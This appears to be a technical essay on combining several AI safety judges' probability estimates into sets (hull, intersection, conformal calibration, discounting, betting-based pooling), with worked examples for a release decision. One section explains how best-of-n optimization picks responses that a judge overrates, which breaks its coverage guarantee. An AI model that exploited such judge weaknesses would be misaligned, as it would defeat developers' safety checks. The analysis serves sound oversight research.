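Elkin also argues for set-valued pools on practical grounds, using the prices at which a group would bet. Consider a ticket that pays $1 if the response is harmful. A judge that assigns probability p to harm values the ticket at p dollars. If the group buys the ticket at price u, that judge's regret is u − p or zero, whichever is larger. If the group sells it at u, the regret is p − u or zero, whichever is larger. Elkin's No Regrets condition requires both regrets to be zero for every member at the group's own prices. The regret exists before anyone knows the outcome, and for an AI judge it is an expected loss according to that judge's estimate.

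A group that adopts the average of 0.183 will buy or sell the ticket for 18.3 cents. If it buys, it overpays by 13.3 cents according to the first judge and 8.3 cents according to the second. If it sells, it undercharges by 21.7 cents according to the third. If the group adopts the hull instead, it buys only at 5 cents or less and sells only at 40 cents or more, so no judge expects a loss from either transaction. Elkin considers a weaker condition that covers only buying or only selling, but a linear pool could satisfy it only by giving all the weight to the lowest or the highest estimate.

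Elkin and Wheeler argue that individuals should respond to disagreement in a similar way. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.55 and an equally good forecaster gives it 0.40. The second won't pay more than 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, which is a sign to the first that 55 cents may be too much. The second has the same reason to suspect that 40 cents is too little to sell for. Each should therefore be willing to buy at 40 cents and sell at 55, which amounts to the interval from 0.40 to 0.55. They add that this is more sensible than retreating to 0.5 in every dispute, since two people who give rain 0.8 and 0.9 still agree that it is likely.

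No Regrets is weak because it counts only the losses from making a bet. Elkin illustrates the condition with a couple who value a used car at $10,000 and $6,000, compromise on $8,000, and then learn from an appraiser that it is worth at most $6,000. If the appraiser had said $10,000, they would have missed a bargain by refusing to pay more than $6,000. Elkin replies that people regret not betting only after they learn the outcome. But when the group refuses to buy the ticket at 10 cents, the third judge's estimate already implies an expected loss of 30 cents, which Elkin's formulas leave out. A pool that always returned the interval from 0 to 1 would also satisfy No Regrets, because a group using it would hardly ever trade. In a release check, withholding a good response is a loss too, and a condition that ignores such losses favors whichever pool leads to the least action.

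### Growth, outliers and weights

Adding a judge can widen the hull or leave it unchanged, but never narrow it. Nau objects that such a pool reflects only the least informative opinions, when a larger panel should at least sometimes give a more precise answer. The effect is strong even if no judge is unreasonable. If judges' estimates are drawn uniformly at random from some range, their hull covers on average half of that range with three judges, 80% with nine, and 90% with nineteen, while the average of their estimates becomes more stable. The problem also arises in combining machine learning classifiers. In *Combining imprecise probability masses with maximal coherent subsets*, Destercke and Antoine describe the union of several probability sets as a poorly informative model.

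Stewart and Ojea Quintana answer that a search for common ground should behave this way, since more parties usually share less. In their view, the group should reduce its uncertainty by gathering evidence, which pooling does not do. This is a good answer if the judges have all seen the same material, but a poor one if each judge brings independent evidence. Three independent judges that each give harm a probability of 0.8 have a hull containing only 0.8, although together they may justify 0.985. Elkin and Wheeler defend staying within the range of opinions, and reject Christensen's view that the doctor should become more confident on hearing a colleague's 96%. But their argument is about peers who have the same evidence, and the judges on many panels do not.

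A single bad judge can also make the hull almost useless. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine an expert who knows the pooling rule and submits an extreme opinion, stretching the group's range to something like 0.01 to 0.99. A faulty AI judge could have the same effect. If nineteen judges give harm a probability of 0.05 and a broken one gives it 0.99, the average is 0.097, but the hull runs from 0.05 to 0.99. The hull would be the same if the panel had only one judge at 0.05 and one at 0.99.

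Nau also objects that the hull offers no way to give better-informed judges more weight. Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that a group need not seek consensus with everyone, and that a member who knows less can report a more cautious opinion. They also distinguish finding common ground from using opinions as evidence. An outsider doing the latter can allow for each judge's reliability when updating. For a developer, the first reply means testing judges on cases with known answers and removing the bad ones. This is still a crude form of weighting, since each judge gets either full influence or none.

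Nau prefers a rule that attaches confidence weights to the judges' probability bounds. Another option stays closer to the hull but permits only some weightings of the judges. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, study experts who share a decision maker's values and, like the decision maker, rank options by their lowest expected value. They show that respecting the experts' unanimous preferences in a certain sense is equivalent to pooling with some set of permitted weightings. That set contains a single weighting for the linear pool and every weighting for the hull. Hill (2012), in *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, shows that no other kind of rule respects unanimity if the decision maker's valuation of an option may depend only on the experts' valuations of it.

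Suppose a developer limits the influence of outliers by allowing no judge more than half the weight. The interval in the example shrinks from 0.05–0.40 to 0.075–0.25, and no single judge can set either end. But with a fixed restriction like this, pooling is no longer externally Bayesian, so the result depends on whether the developer pools or updates first. With evidence four times as likely under harm, pooling first gives an upper limit of 0.57, while updating first gives 0.52.

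### When learning widens the interval

Evidence usually narrows a credal set in the long run, but it can widen the set at first. Sometimes this is unsurprising, as in Lyon's example of learning that a friend who had supplied some of the evidence was lying. In a stranger case, called dilation, the interval for an event widens whatever the evidence turns out to be. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) investigates when this happens.

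A panel of two judges can produce it. Suppose both give a response a 0.15 probability of harm before checking whether it contains a safety disclaimer, and both think a disclaimer is as likely as not. The first judge treats a disclaimer as a sign that the topic is dangerous, and the second treats it as a sign that the response is careful. (These figures are invented.)

| | Before checking | Disclaimer present | Disclaimer absent |
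|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Second judge | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Equal average | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Hull pool | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.25 |

Before the check, the pool is a single number below the limit of 0.2, and releasing the response has an expected value of +0.25. After the check, the pool is an interval with values above and below the limit, whether or not there is a disclaimer.

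This can make free information look harmful. Suppose the system releases a response only if its lowest expected value is positive. Without the check, it releases the response, for an expected gain of 0.25. With the check, the lowest expected value is −0.25 whatever the result, so the system always withholds the response and gains nothing. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that this conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision. The conflict is especially awkward here because the check would help a system that used either judge alone. That system would release the response in the case its judge rates safe and withhold it in the other, for an expected gain of 0.375.

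Defenders of credal sets reply that the judges disagreed from the start about what a disclaimer means, and the check only made that disagreement relevant to harm. Before the check, the judges' largest disagreement about any event was 0.2, over whether the response is either harmful with a disclaimer or harmless without one. After the check, it is still 0.2 but is now about harm, so their opinions as a whole have not moved further apart. *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* therefore questions the common description of dilation as the opposite of opinions converging on shared evidence. If both judges had considered disclaimers irrelevant, the interval would not have changed, by the result about irrelevance. The average of 0.15 is stable in this example only because the two judges' opposite conclusions cancel out.

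This explains the wider interval, but a system that withholds every response after the check still loses the 0.25. One way to avoid that is to choose a plan before checking. Releasing the response whatever the check shows has an expected value of +0.25 under both judges. Releasing it only when there is no disclaimer has an expected value of +0.375 under the first judge and −0.125 under the second. A cautious system that compared these plans in advance would choose to release whatever the check shows, but it would then have to keep to that plan after seeing an interval that would normally lead it to withhold.

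## How a single judge can report a set, and how to check it

The convex hull pool works with judges that each give a single probability, because their different estimates define the set. The intersection pool keeps only the distributions that every judge's credal set contains, so it is informative only if each judge reports a range. The single estimates 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40 have an empty intersection, and so do 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, even though they are close. Most AI judges don't report a range, so a developer has to ask for one or construct it.

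### Asking for two numbers

Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, prompt a model for a lower and an upper probability that each possible answer is correct. The prompt defines these as the smallest probability the model considers "plausible" and the largest it considers "defensible". A program then adds up the lower probabilities and repeats the question if the total exceeds 1. Lower probabilities of 0.3 for harmful and 0.8 for harmless would fail, because they amount to paying $1.10 for two tickets, one on each answer, when only one can pay out $1.

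The check catches incoherence but not overconfidence, so an interval from 0.01 to 0.02 passes even if the response is very dangerous. To test whether the intervals are informative, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini puzzles in which it had to infer a rule for scrambling letters from up to 80 examples. With more examples, the model's errors and the imprecision of its intervals fell at about the same rate, while its ordinary stated confidence stayed too low. Randomly changing letters to lower case made several answers equally acceptable, which reduced the ordinary confidence but hardly affected the imprecision of the intervals. So in these puzzles the intervals distinguished a lack of knowledge from an ambiguous question, which a single probability of 0.5 can't do.

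The gains were smaller on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues measured how often a wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a right one, where 0.5 is chance. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for intervals raised this figure from 0.73 to 0.79, but for GPT-5 it was 0.86 with or without them. These tests show that imprecise intervals can help predict errors. They don't show that the true probability lies inside the intervals, and they didn't involve judging other models' responses.

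*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that language models mostly state confidence levels between 80% and 100%, and mostly in multiples of 5. If a judge chooses its bounds in the same way, a lower probability of 0.05 may reflect little more than a preference for round numbers.

### Varying the judge

A developer can instead ask the judge for a single probability several times, changing something each time, and use the lowest and highest answers as an interval. The interval's meaning depends on what changed. Rewording the instructions tests sensitivity to wording, repeated sampling tests the randomness of the output, and repeated fine-tuning tests how much the result depends on training choices. A narrow interval shows only that the answers are consistent, so a judge that answers 0.02 every time may still be wrong.

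Yang and colleagues tried this with five random runs per question and got mixed results. With GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, the spread between runs scored 0.88, slightly better than asking for bounds. With Gemini on the unambiguous questions from the AmbigQA benchmark, the spread scored 0.60, compared with 0.71 for asking for bounds and 0.67 for ordinary stated confidence.

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* varies the fine-tuning by training several adapters (small sets of additional weights) on top of one unchanged language model, using different settings and resampled data. The paper acknowledges that errors from the shared model can remain even when every adapter agrees. Adding adapters, runs or prompts can never narrow an interval, just as adding judges never narrows the hull. A developer comparing the widths of two judges' intervals therefore has to use the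 same number of adapters, runs or prompts for both.

### Keeping every model that fits nearly as well

The methods above leave it unclear which variations deserve a place in the set. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, use an explicit test. A model's likelihood is the probability it gives to the whole of the training data, and its relative likelihood is

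γ(model) = likelihood of the model / likelihood of the best model.

The credal set contains the predictions of every model whose relative likelihood γ is at least a threshold α. Suppose a fair coin lands heads six times in ten. The best-fitting bias is 0.6, and the true bias of 0.5 has a relative likelihood of 0.82. A threshold of 0.9 gives an interval from 0.53 to 0.67, which excludes the true bias. A threshold of 0.5 gives an interval from 0.41 to 0.77, which includes it but is about two and a half times as wide.

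Nobody can list every neural network that passes the test, so Löhr and colleagues approximate the set with an ensemble. Networks trained in the usual way tend to cluster around the best one. To spread them out, the method stops training each network at a different relative likelihood between α and 1. It also initializes each network to assign nearly all its probability to one answer, and varies that answer across networks, so the initial set covers almost every possible prediction and shrinks during training.

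Löhr and colleagues tested this on classification benchmarks, but the definition applies to reward models too. A reward model's likelihood is the probability that its scores give to all the human choices in its training data. With α at 0.5, a model's total loss can exceed the best model's by at most 0.69. Over 50,000 comparisons that is about 0.000014 each, so even this threshold admits only models that fit the data almost equally well. Such models can still disagree about responses unlike any in the data, which is where a developer most needs the warning. They are less likely to disagree about a mistake that the raters made consistently, because every model that fits the data well will have learned it.

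### Calibrating a set on labeled cases

None of these methods guarantees that the set contains the right distribution, but conformal prediction does, under one important assumption. It measures the judge's past errors and makes the set large enough to allow for them. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Caprio, Stutz and colleagues, 2024) applies it to cases where human raters disagree about the label. The procedure has four steps.

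1. Collect n calibration cases that several people have labeled, and record the share of people who chose each label.
2. Run the judge on each case and score how well its output fits those shares. Caprio and colleagues use the judge's average score for the labels, weighted by the shares: e(x, λ) = λ₁E(x, 1) + … + λ_K E(x, K). Here λₖ is the share of people who chose label k, and E(x, k) is the judge's score for that label, such as its probability.
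3. Choose an error rate α and sort the n results from worst fit to best. The threshold τ is the result in position α(n + 1), rounded down. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, it is the tenth worst.
4. For a new case, keep every distribution λ for which e(x, λ) is at least τ.

Caprio and colleagues prove that the resulting set is closed and convex, and that it contains the new case's true distribution with probability at least 1 − α if the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases. Exchangeable means that reordering the cases would not change their joint probability. The new case is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 10% chance of being among the ten worst fits.

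This guarantee holds for any measure of fit, but some measures give odd sets. Suppose τ is 0.6. With the weighted average, a judge that puts the probability of harm at 0.10 gets an interval from 0 to 0.375. A judge that puts it at 0.40 gets the single value 0, which excludes its own estimate. A simpler measure is the distance between the judge's probability and the share of raters who saw harm. If 90 of the 99 distances are 0.18 or less, each estimate becomes an interval of 0.18 either way. If this were true of all three judges in the example, their intervals would be 0 to 0.23, 0 to 0.28 and 0.22 to 0.58. These overlap between 0.22 and 0.23, although the original estimates had nothing in common. (If they had not overlapped, at least one would have had to be wrong.)

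Caprio and colleagues tested their sets on synthetic data, photographs and dermatology cases, and coverage matched the guaranteed level each time. The closest tests for AI judges concern ratings. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) used nine conformal methods to put intervals around language models' scores for summaries and reasoning, and found that average coverage rose to the 90% target as the calibration set grew. Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, extends this to panels of three language models by averaging the endpoints of their intervals and recalibrating the result on separate cases. These intervals are not credal sets, because they predict where a human rating will fall rather than which probabilities are plausible.

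The guarantee also covers only the labels that people would give, so if the raters all miss a kind of harm, the set won't reflect it. Caprio and colleagues assume that the same raters would label the calibration cases and the new one. The 90% is an average over cases, so coverage could be 45% on a type of request that makes up a tenth of the traffic and 95% on the rest.

### Why optimization breaks the guarantee

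A policy optimized against the judge produces cases that are not exchangeable with the calibration cases. The developer calibrates on ordinary responses, but best-of-n sampling favors responses that the judge overrates.

Suppose a judge's intervals are right for 95% of ordinary responses, and the judge badly overrates the other 5%. In the worst case, these overrated responses always get the highest scores. Best-of-16 sampling then returns an overrated response whenever the 16 draws include one, which happens 56% of the time if the draws are independent. Coverage falls from 95% to 44%, although neither the judge nor the policy has changed.

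For best-of-n sampling, a developer can fix this by calibrating on a fresh set of human-labeled winners. The problem is harder to fix in training, because each update changes the policy and therefore the responses the judge sees. Caprio et al. and Liu both split their datasets at random into calibration and test cases, so their results don't show how well coverage holds under optimization.

### Never wrong and never useful

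A valid coverage guarantee isn't enough to make a judge useful. A judge that always reports the interval from 0 to 1 will always include the true probability of harm. But across that interval, the expected value of releasing the response in the example runs from −4 to +1, so a system that released only when the lowest value was positive would withhold every response. An interval from 0.05 to 0.15 might not contain the true probability, but the system would release the response, because the expected value is at least +0.25 throughout the interval.

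*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) tested eight conformal methods on a judge that rates responses to images from 1 to 5. After rounding to whole ratings, some methods gave every response the interval from 1 to 5. The best-balanced method reached 90% coverage, but its intervals spanned about three-quarters of the scale on average. In Caprio and colleagues' dermatology test, the predicted sets usually contained all three possible risk levels (low, medium and high). By contrast, the methods with narrower intervals in Liu's tests often missed the 90% coverage target, and many of their results were below 85%.

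Löhr and colleagues therefore report coverage together with efficiency, which is one minus the average width of the intervals. One method is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. A developer who checks a judge this way also needs an estimate of the true probabilities, because a single response that turns out to be harmful can't show whether an interval of 0.05 to 0.40 was right. The developer must either have several people label each response, or group responses with similar intervals and check whether the share that proves harmful falls inside them.

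### Rewarding an honest interval

It would be convenient to combine width and coverage into one score that rewards honesty. For single probabilities, such scores exist. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a judge gets the best expected score only by reporting its actual estimate. Squared error is an example. If a judge's estimate of harm is 0.10 and it reports q, its expected penalty is

0.10 × (1 − q)² + 0.90 × q² = 0.09 + (q − 0.10)²,

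which is lowest when q is 0.10.

In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) proved that no single-number score is strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities. However, they found a strictly proper rule for forecasters who compare options by their lowest expected value. It ranks reports on one criterion and breaks ties with another. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler slightly generalize the impossibility result and use it against the philosopher Jim Joyce, who holds both that beliefs are rational because of their closeness to the truth and that they can be imprecise.

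Singh and colleagues prove a version of the impossibility result in which an honest report must do at least as well as any other under every distribution in the judge's set. The interval from 0 to 1 helps show why this is impossible. Suppose one judge's estimate is exactly 0.10 and another judge has no idea, so its honest report is "0 to 1". If the probability of harm is 0.10, "0.10" must do at least as well as "0 to 1" for the first judge, and the reverse must hold for the second, whose set includes 0.10. The two reports must therefore tie. The second judge's set also includes every other probability, so "0.10" can't do better than "0 to 1" at any of them. A report's expected score, plotted against the probability of harm, is a straight line. If one line touches another at 0.10 and never rises above it, the two must be the same line. The same argument works for every report short of certainty,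 so all of them must earn the same score.

Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by involving the forecast's user, who announces how they will turn the set into a decision. The judge then receives a share of the payoff. This isn't enough if the user always assumes the worst, because only the upper probability matters then, and a judge whose set is 0.05 to 0.40 does equally well by reporting 0.40 alone. So the user announces a range of possible weightings of the set's extreme points and draws one at random after the judge has reported. Any point in the interval might then determine the decision, which gives the judge a reason to report both ends correctly.

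The proof needs each probability to have its own best action, which a choice between releasing and withholding doesn't provide. Reports of 0.05 to 0.40 and 0.11 to 0.32 lead to the same decision under every weighting, because both averages cross 0.2 when the upper end has 43% of the weight. A developer could meet the condition by using the weighted average as a forecast and scoring the judge on the forecast's squared error. The judge must also apply the user's weighting to its own set when it calculates its expected score, and the score has to influence what it reports. Prompting a language model doesn't give the score that influence, so the developer would have to train the model on it. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work.

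## Pooling by intersection, and what to do when it is empty

The intersection pool keeps only the values that every judge allows. Suppose the three judges in the example now report intervals for the probability of harm, again with invented figures. The first reports 0.02 to 0.10, the second 0.05 to 0.20, and the third 0.30 to 0.50. The first two intervals overlap from 0.05 to 0.10, which is narrower than either interval, and releasing the response has an expected value of at least +0.50 anywhere in that range. The third interval overlaps with neither of the others, so the intersection pool of all three is empty.

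*Coherent lower previsions in systems modelling* (de Cooman and Troffaes, 2004) derives the intersection rule from trust in the experts. It defines trusting an expert as being willing to pay any price for a bet that the expert would pay. The most cautious opinion compatible with trusting every expert is then the intersection of their credal sets. The rule therefore assumes that every judge's set contains the right distribution. Bronevich (2015), in *A Generalization of the Conjunction Rule for Aggregating Contradictory Sources of Information*, contrasts this with the hull, which requires only that at least one source is reliable.

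If the premise is true, intersection is an efficient way to pool. A judge that knows nothing and reports 0 to 1 leaves the intersection unchanged, whereas it would widen the hull to the full range. But intersection also gives overconfident judges too much influence. If the second judge reported 0.05 to 0.051 for no good reason, pooling it with the first judge would give 0.05 to 0.051. Nau objects that the intersection reflects only the most extreme opinions, when the pooled opinion of a large panel ought to settle near some kind of average. Intersection also provides no way to weight the judges.

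### What an empty intersection proves

If there is one right distribution, an empty intersection proves that at least one judge's set leaves it out. It also means that no one can act on every judge's opinion. For example, if a ticket pays $1 when the response is harmful, the third judge would buy it for 30 cents and the first would sell it for 10. Anyone who adopted both judges' prices could buy at 30 and sell at 10, losing 20 cents whether or not the response is harmful.

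How surprising an empty intersection should be depends on the judges' coverage guarantees. *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2024) gives the standard bound that if each of K sets contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α, their intersection contains it with probability at least 1 − Kα, however the judges' errors are related. For three judges with 95% coverage, the bound is 0.85. The intersection can be empty only if at least one judge's set misses the truth, so it should be empty in at most 15% of cases.

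One empty intersection is therefore consistent with all three guarantees, since each allows some misses. But if 300 out of 1,000 comparable responses produce an empty intersection, at least one guarantee has almost certainly failed, though the count doesn't show which one. The test gets weaker as the panel grows. With twenty judges the bound is zero, and keeping it at 0.85 would require 99.25% coverage from each judge, which usually means wider intervals.

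A developer also has to check that the judges estimate the same thing. The guarantee from Caprio and colleagues, for instance, assumes the raters stay the same. If the developer calibrated the first judge on one group of raters and the third on another, each interval could be right about its own group, and the empty intersection would not show that either judge had failed.

An overlap proves even less. The first two judges could agree on 0.05 to 0.10 because they share a blind spot.

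### Falling back to the hull

The simplest fix is to use the intersection if it is nonempty and the hull otherwise. De Cooman and Troffaes propose the hull for conflicting experts, assuming that at least one has a reasonable model. Here the hull runs from 0.02 to 0.50, so the expected value of release ranges from −1.50 to +0.90. If each judge's interval has 95% coverage, the hull has at least 95%, because it can miss the true value only when every judge's interval does.

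The problem with switching between the two rules is that a small change in one expert's opinion can transform the result, as Troffaes (2006) points out in *Generalising the conjunction rule for aggregating conflicting expert opinions*. Suppose one judge reports 0.05 to 0.20 and another reports 0.20 to 0.50. The pool is 0.20, the only value they share. If the second judge raises its lower bound by only 0.01, to 0.21, the ranges no longer overlap and the pool becomes the whole range from 0.05 to 0.50, which is nearly useless.

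The hull also doesn't show whether the judges were in conflict or merely vague, as Gajdos and Vergnaud note in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*. A pipeline that falls back to the hull should therefore at least record the fallback.

### Groups of judges that agree

A less drastic approach is to look for agreement within parts of the panel. A maximal coherent subset is a group of judges whose credal sets share at least one distribution, where adding any other judge would make the intersection empty. The example has two such groups. The first two judges form one, with a pool of 0.05 to 0.10, and the third judge alone forms the other, with 0.30 to 0.50.

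A developer could keep the two results separate. This preserves the most information, since release is acceptable throughout one range and unacceptable throughout the other. Taking their hull gives 0.05 to 0.50, which is hardly narrower than the hull of all three judges. Destercke and Antoine also consider averaging the groups' bounds, weighted by group size. Here that gives 0.13 to 0.23, which includes the release limit of 0.2.

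Another option is to keep only the largest group. In this example, that gives the same result as the majority vote of Gasparin and Ramdas, which keeps every value that more than half of the judges' intervals contain. They show that if each of three judges has 95% coverage, the majority vote has at least 92.5%. This guarantee is better than the intersection's 85%, but it also holds only on average over cases. If the intersections were empty in 7.5% of cases, the majority vote could be wrong in all of them without violating the guarantee.

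Finding the groups is easy with three judges and two outcomes, but the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every panel. One reason is that there can be very many groups. Suppose twenty judges are split into ten pairs, and each pair assesses a different type of harm. One judge in each pair gives that harm a probability of at most 0.01, and the other gives it at least 0.02. A maximal coherent group contains exactly one judge from each pair, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such groups.

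Comparing judges two at a time can also miss an empty intersection. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and each of three judges assigns a probability of at least 0.4 to a different one. Any two judges are compatible because their minimums add up to only 0.8, but no distribution satisfies all three, since the probabilities would have to add up to at least 1.2.

With only two outcomes, neither complication arises. Destercke and Antoine adopt an algorithm from earlier work that finds the groups by sorting the endpoints of the judges' intervals. It goes through the endpoints in increasing order, adding a judge to the current group when that judge's interval begins and removing the judge when it ends. Whenever an end comes directly after a beginning in this order, the algorithm records the group before removing the judge. In the example, the first two judges are both in the group by 0.05,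 and the algorithm records them together when the first interval ends at 0.10. It records the third judge alone at 0.50.

They repeat the process one outcome at a time for judges that give an interval for each of several outcomes, splitting the groups further at each step. In their example with four sources, the first outcome leaves two overlapping groups, {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4}. The second splits these into {1, 2}, {3} and {2, 4}, and the third changes nothing. This is fast, but it only yields candidate groups. It would accept the three judges that each require 0.4, because their intervals overlap on each outcome separately. The program must then check the totals, and either search the failed group exhaustively or widen its members' intervals until they are compatible.

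Destercke and Antoine tested the approach on three standard datasets, using forests of 10, 20 and 50 decision trees, a simple kind of classifier. On satellite images with 50 trees, ordinary voting, the largest coherent group alone, and a weighted average of the five largest groups each classified 89% of cases correctly, while the hull of those five groups classified 85% correctly. When the hull method could name several classes, its answer included the right class 97% of the time, but it scored only 0.63 on a measure that gives less credit for longer lists. Using only the largest group was risky on a small dataset about animals, where with 20 trees it classified 79% of cases correctly, against 93% for voting and 91% for a single tree.

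Destercke and Antoine conclude that joining many groups can quickly make the result uninformative. Their trees were trained on the same kind of data and made ordinary classification errors, so the results are only loosely relevant to a panel of AI judges. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that finding coherent groups will beat a simple vote when the aim is a single answer.

### Discounting until the judges meet

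Instead of dividing the panel, a developer can trust every judge a little less. Discounting mixes each credal set with total ignorance, the interval from 0 to 1, giving ignorance a weight e. An interval from l to u becomes

(1 − e)l to (1 − e)u + e.

The developer raises e until the intervals meet. Destercke and Antoine take this correction from Moral and Sagrado and use it for groups that fail the check on totals.

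In the example, the first judge's upper bound has to meet the third judge's lower bound:

0.10(1 − e) + e = 0.30(1 − e), so e = 1/6.

The three intervals are then roughly 0.02 to 0.25, 0.04 to 0.33 and 0.25 to 0.58, and the only value they share is 0.25. At that probability, releasing the response has an expected value of −0.25, so the system withholds it.

The weight e is a useful measure of conflict. With two outcomes, it equals gap / (1 + gap), where the gap is the highest lower bound minus the lowest upper bound. A gap of 0.01 needs a discount of about 1%, so a trivial conflict leads to only a small adjustment, unlike with the switch to the hull.

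The answer 0.25 is much harder to defend. Discounting makes every judge less certain, yet the pool is a single precise number, and the second judge had no influence on it. The precision comes from stopping at the smallest discount that works, and nothing in the method shows that this discount is the right one. If e were 1/4, the shared range would be 0.225 to 0.325, and if e were above 1/3, the range would include values on both sides of the 0.2 limit.

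Troffaes's version allows a different level of trust in each expert. A developer sets a minimum trust for each judge, and the method divides a total weight of 1 among the coherent groups. These include groups that are not maximal and an empty group that represents total ignorance. The groups that contain a given judge must together receive at least that judge's minimum. The lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest weighted averages that these constraints permit.

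If the judges' sets intersect, full trust in every judge gives back the intersection. In the example, the highest equal trust the constraints allow is 0.5, with half the weight on the first two judges as a group and half on the third. The pooled range is then 0.175 to 0.30. If the developer instead trusts the first two judges at 0.7 and the third at 0.3, the range is 0.125 to 0.22. When every pair of judges conflicts, the method becomes an ordinary linear pool, mixed with total ignorance if the trust levels add up to less than 1.

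### Letting judges stake different amounts

Nau traces the emptiness problem to an assumption about betting. If every expert accepts small bets with no limit on the total, an opponent will always bet with whoever offers the best price. The opponent then sees only the highest lower probability and the lowest upper probability, which together give the intersection. If each expert has a limited stake, the opponent has a reason to bet with all of them, so all their opinions count.

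In Nau's first method, an expert can give several intervals for the same event, each with a confidence weight. The weight is the share of the stake that the expert would risk betting at the prices set by the interval's endpoints. Wider intervals get more confidence. These bets define a curve over the possible probabilities of the event. If an opponent believes the probability is x, the curve's height at x is one minus the profit the opponent would expect to make from the expert, as a share of the stake. If x is within the expert's narrowest interval, the opponent sees no profitable bet, so the height is 1.

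Nau pools the experts by averaging their curves, weighted by the size of their stakes. The result exists even when the experts' intervals have no point in common. Conflict only lowers the combined curve's peak below 1, and the shortfall is the profit an opponent could guarantee by betting with all the experts. In Nau's example, one expert gives an event an upper probability of 0.4 and another gives it a lower probability of 0.5. Their combined curve peaks at 0.95, which Nau describes as 5% incoherence.

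The calculation for the three judges is short if each puts its whole stake on its interval and all the stakes are equal. The curves of the first two judges fall above their upper bounds, and the third judge's curve falls below its lower bound. At 0.30, the heights are

(1 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.78, (1 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.875, and 1.

Their average is 0.884, the peak of the combined curve, so an opponent could lock in a profit of 11.6% of the total stake.

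The peak is at 0.30, even though two of the three judges put the probability of harm at 0.20 or less, because the method measures disagreement by betting profits. The third judge values the ticket at 30 cents or more, so someone who thought it was worth only 10 cents could expect to win two-thirds of that judge's stake. Someone who thought it was worth 30 cents could expect to win less than a quarter of the first judge's stake. The peak stays at 0.30 as long as the third judge has more than 26% of the total stake. It is at 0.20 if that share is between 14% and 26%, and at 0.10 if the share is smaller.

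Nau's second method has the experts bet with each other first. Each bet changes how much an expert would value extra money if the event happened, which changes the prices at which that expert will keep betting. They trade until no profitable bets remain, and their final prices always overlap. In Nau's example, two experts have intervals of 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.5. If the second can tolerate twice as much risk as the first, they settle on 0.3652.

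That number is also the geometric pool of 0.3 and 0.4, with twice as much weight on 0.4. If the three judges are equally tolerant of risk, the same calculation for them gives 0.179, the equally weighted geometric pool of 0.10 and 0.30. This price is inside the second judge's interval, so that judge never trades. At 0.179 the system would release the response, for an expected gain of 0.10.

Nau stresses that such prices combine beliefs with attitudes to money, and that the experts' beliefs may not have changed. AI judges have no money to lose, so a developer would have to simulate both methods by assigning them stakes or a tolerance for risk, which in practice means choosing weights.

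### Unreliable sources and the two doctors

The repairs so far treat the judges' sets as opinions to reconcile. Benavoli and Antonucci (2009), in *Aggregating Imprecise Probabilistic Knowledge*, treat them as evidence. With precise probabilities, their rule is

pooled probability of x ∝ prior(x) × the product, over the judges, of (judge's probability of x) / (judge's prior for x).

If a judge's evidence leaves its estimate equal to its prior, that judge contributes a factor of 1. The rule assumes that the judges' evidence is independent given the true outcome.

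They then generalize the rule to credal sets. A rough version for the example applies the precise formula to every combination of values in the three intervals. If everyone's prior probability of harm is 0.10, the pool runs from 0.036 to 0.69, but with a prior of 0.5 the same intervals give a pool from 0.0005 to 0.027. The results differ because a report of 0.10 is neutral against a prior of 0.10 and strong evidence of safety against a prior of 0.5. This approach therefore needs a base rate for harm, which most prompted judges don't state.

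Benavoli and Antonucci's main example is Lotfi Zadeh's puzzle about two doctors. The first is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, and the second is 99% sure that the patient has a contusion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumor and zero to the other doctor's diagnosis. Multiplying their probabilities leaves only the tumor, which therefore gets a probability of 1 although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

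They add a variable for whether each doctor is reliable and treat an unreliable doctor's opinion as total ignorance. If both doctors are reliable, the tumor is certain, because each has ruled out the other's diagnosis. But such a sharp conflict suggests that at least one of them is unreliable. In that case, if the three diagnoses have equal priors, meningitis and contusion each get a probability between one third and one half.

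Benavoli and Antonucci conclude from this that the patient does not have a tumor, but their formulas don't support such a strong claim. If each doctor is reliable 80% of the time, the tumor's upper probability is about 0.33, and even at 99% reliability it is 0.27. It approaches zero only as the reliability approaches 1. Still, a rule that multiplies judges' probabilities needs some allowance for judges that are wrong.

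### How the repairs compare

Applied to the same three intervals, the repairs lead to different decisions.

| Repair | Pooled probability of harm | Expected value of release |
|---|---|---|
| Hull | 0.02 to 0.50 | −1.50 to +0.90 |
| Largest coherent group | 0.05 to 0.10 | +0.50 to +0.75 |
| Coherent groups, joined by a hull | 0.05 to 0.50 | −1.50 to +0.75 |
| Coherent groups, averaged by size | 0.13 to 0.23 | −0.17 to +0.33 |
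| Smallest discount | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Equal trust (Troffaes) | 0.175 to 0.30 | −0.50 to +0.13 |
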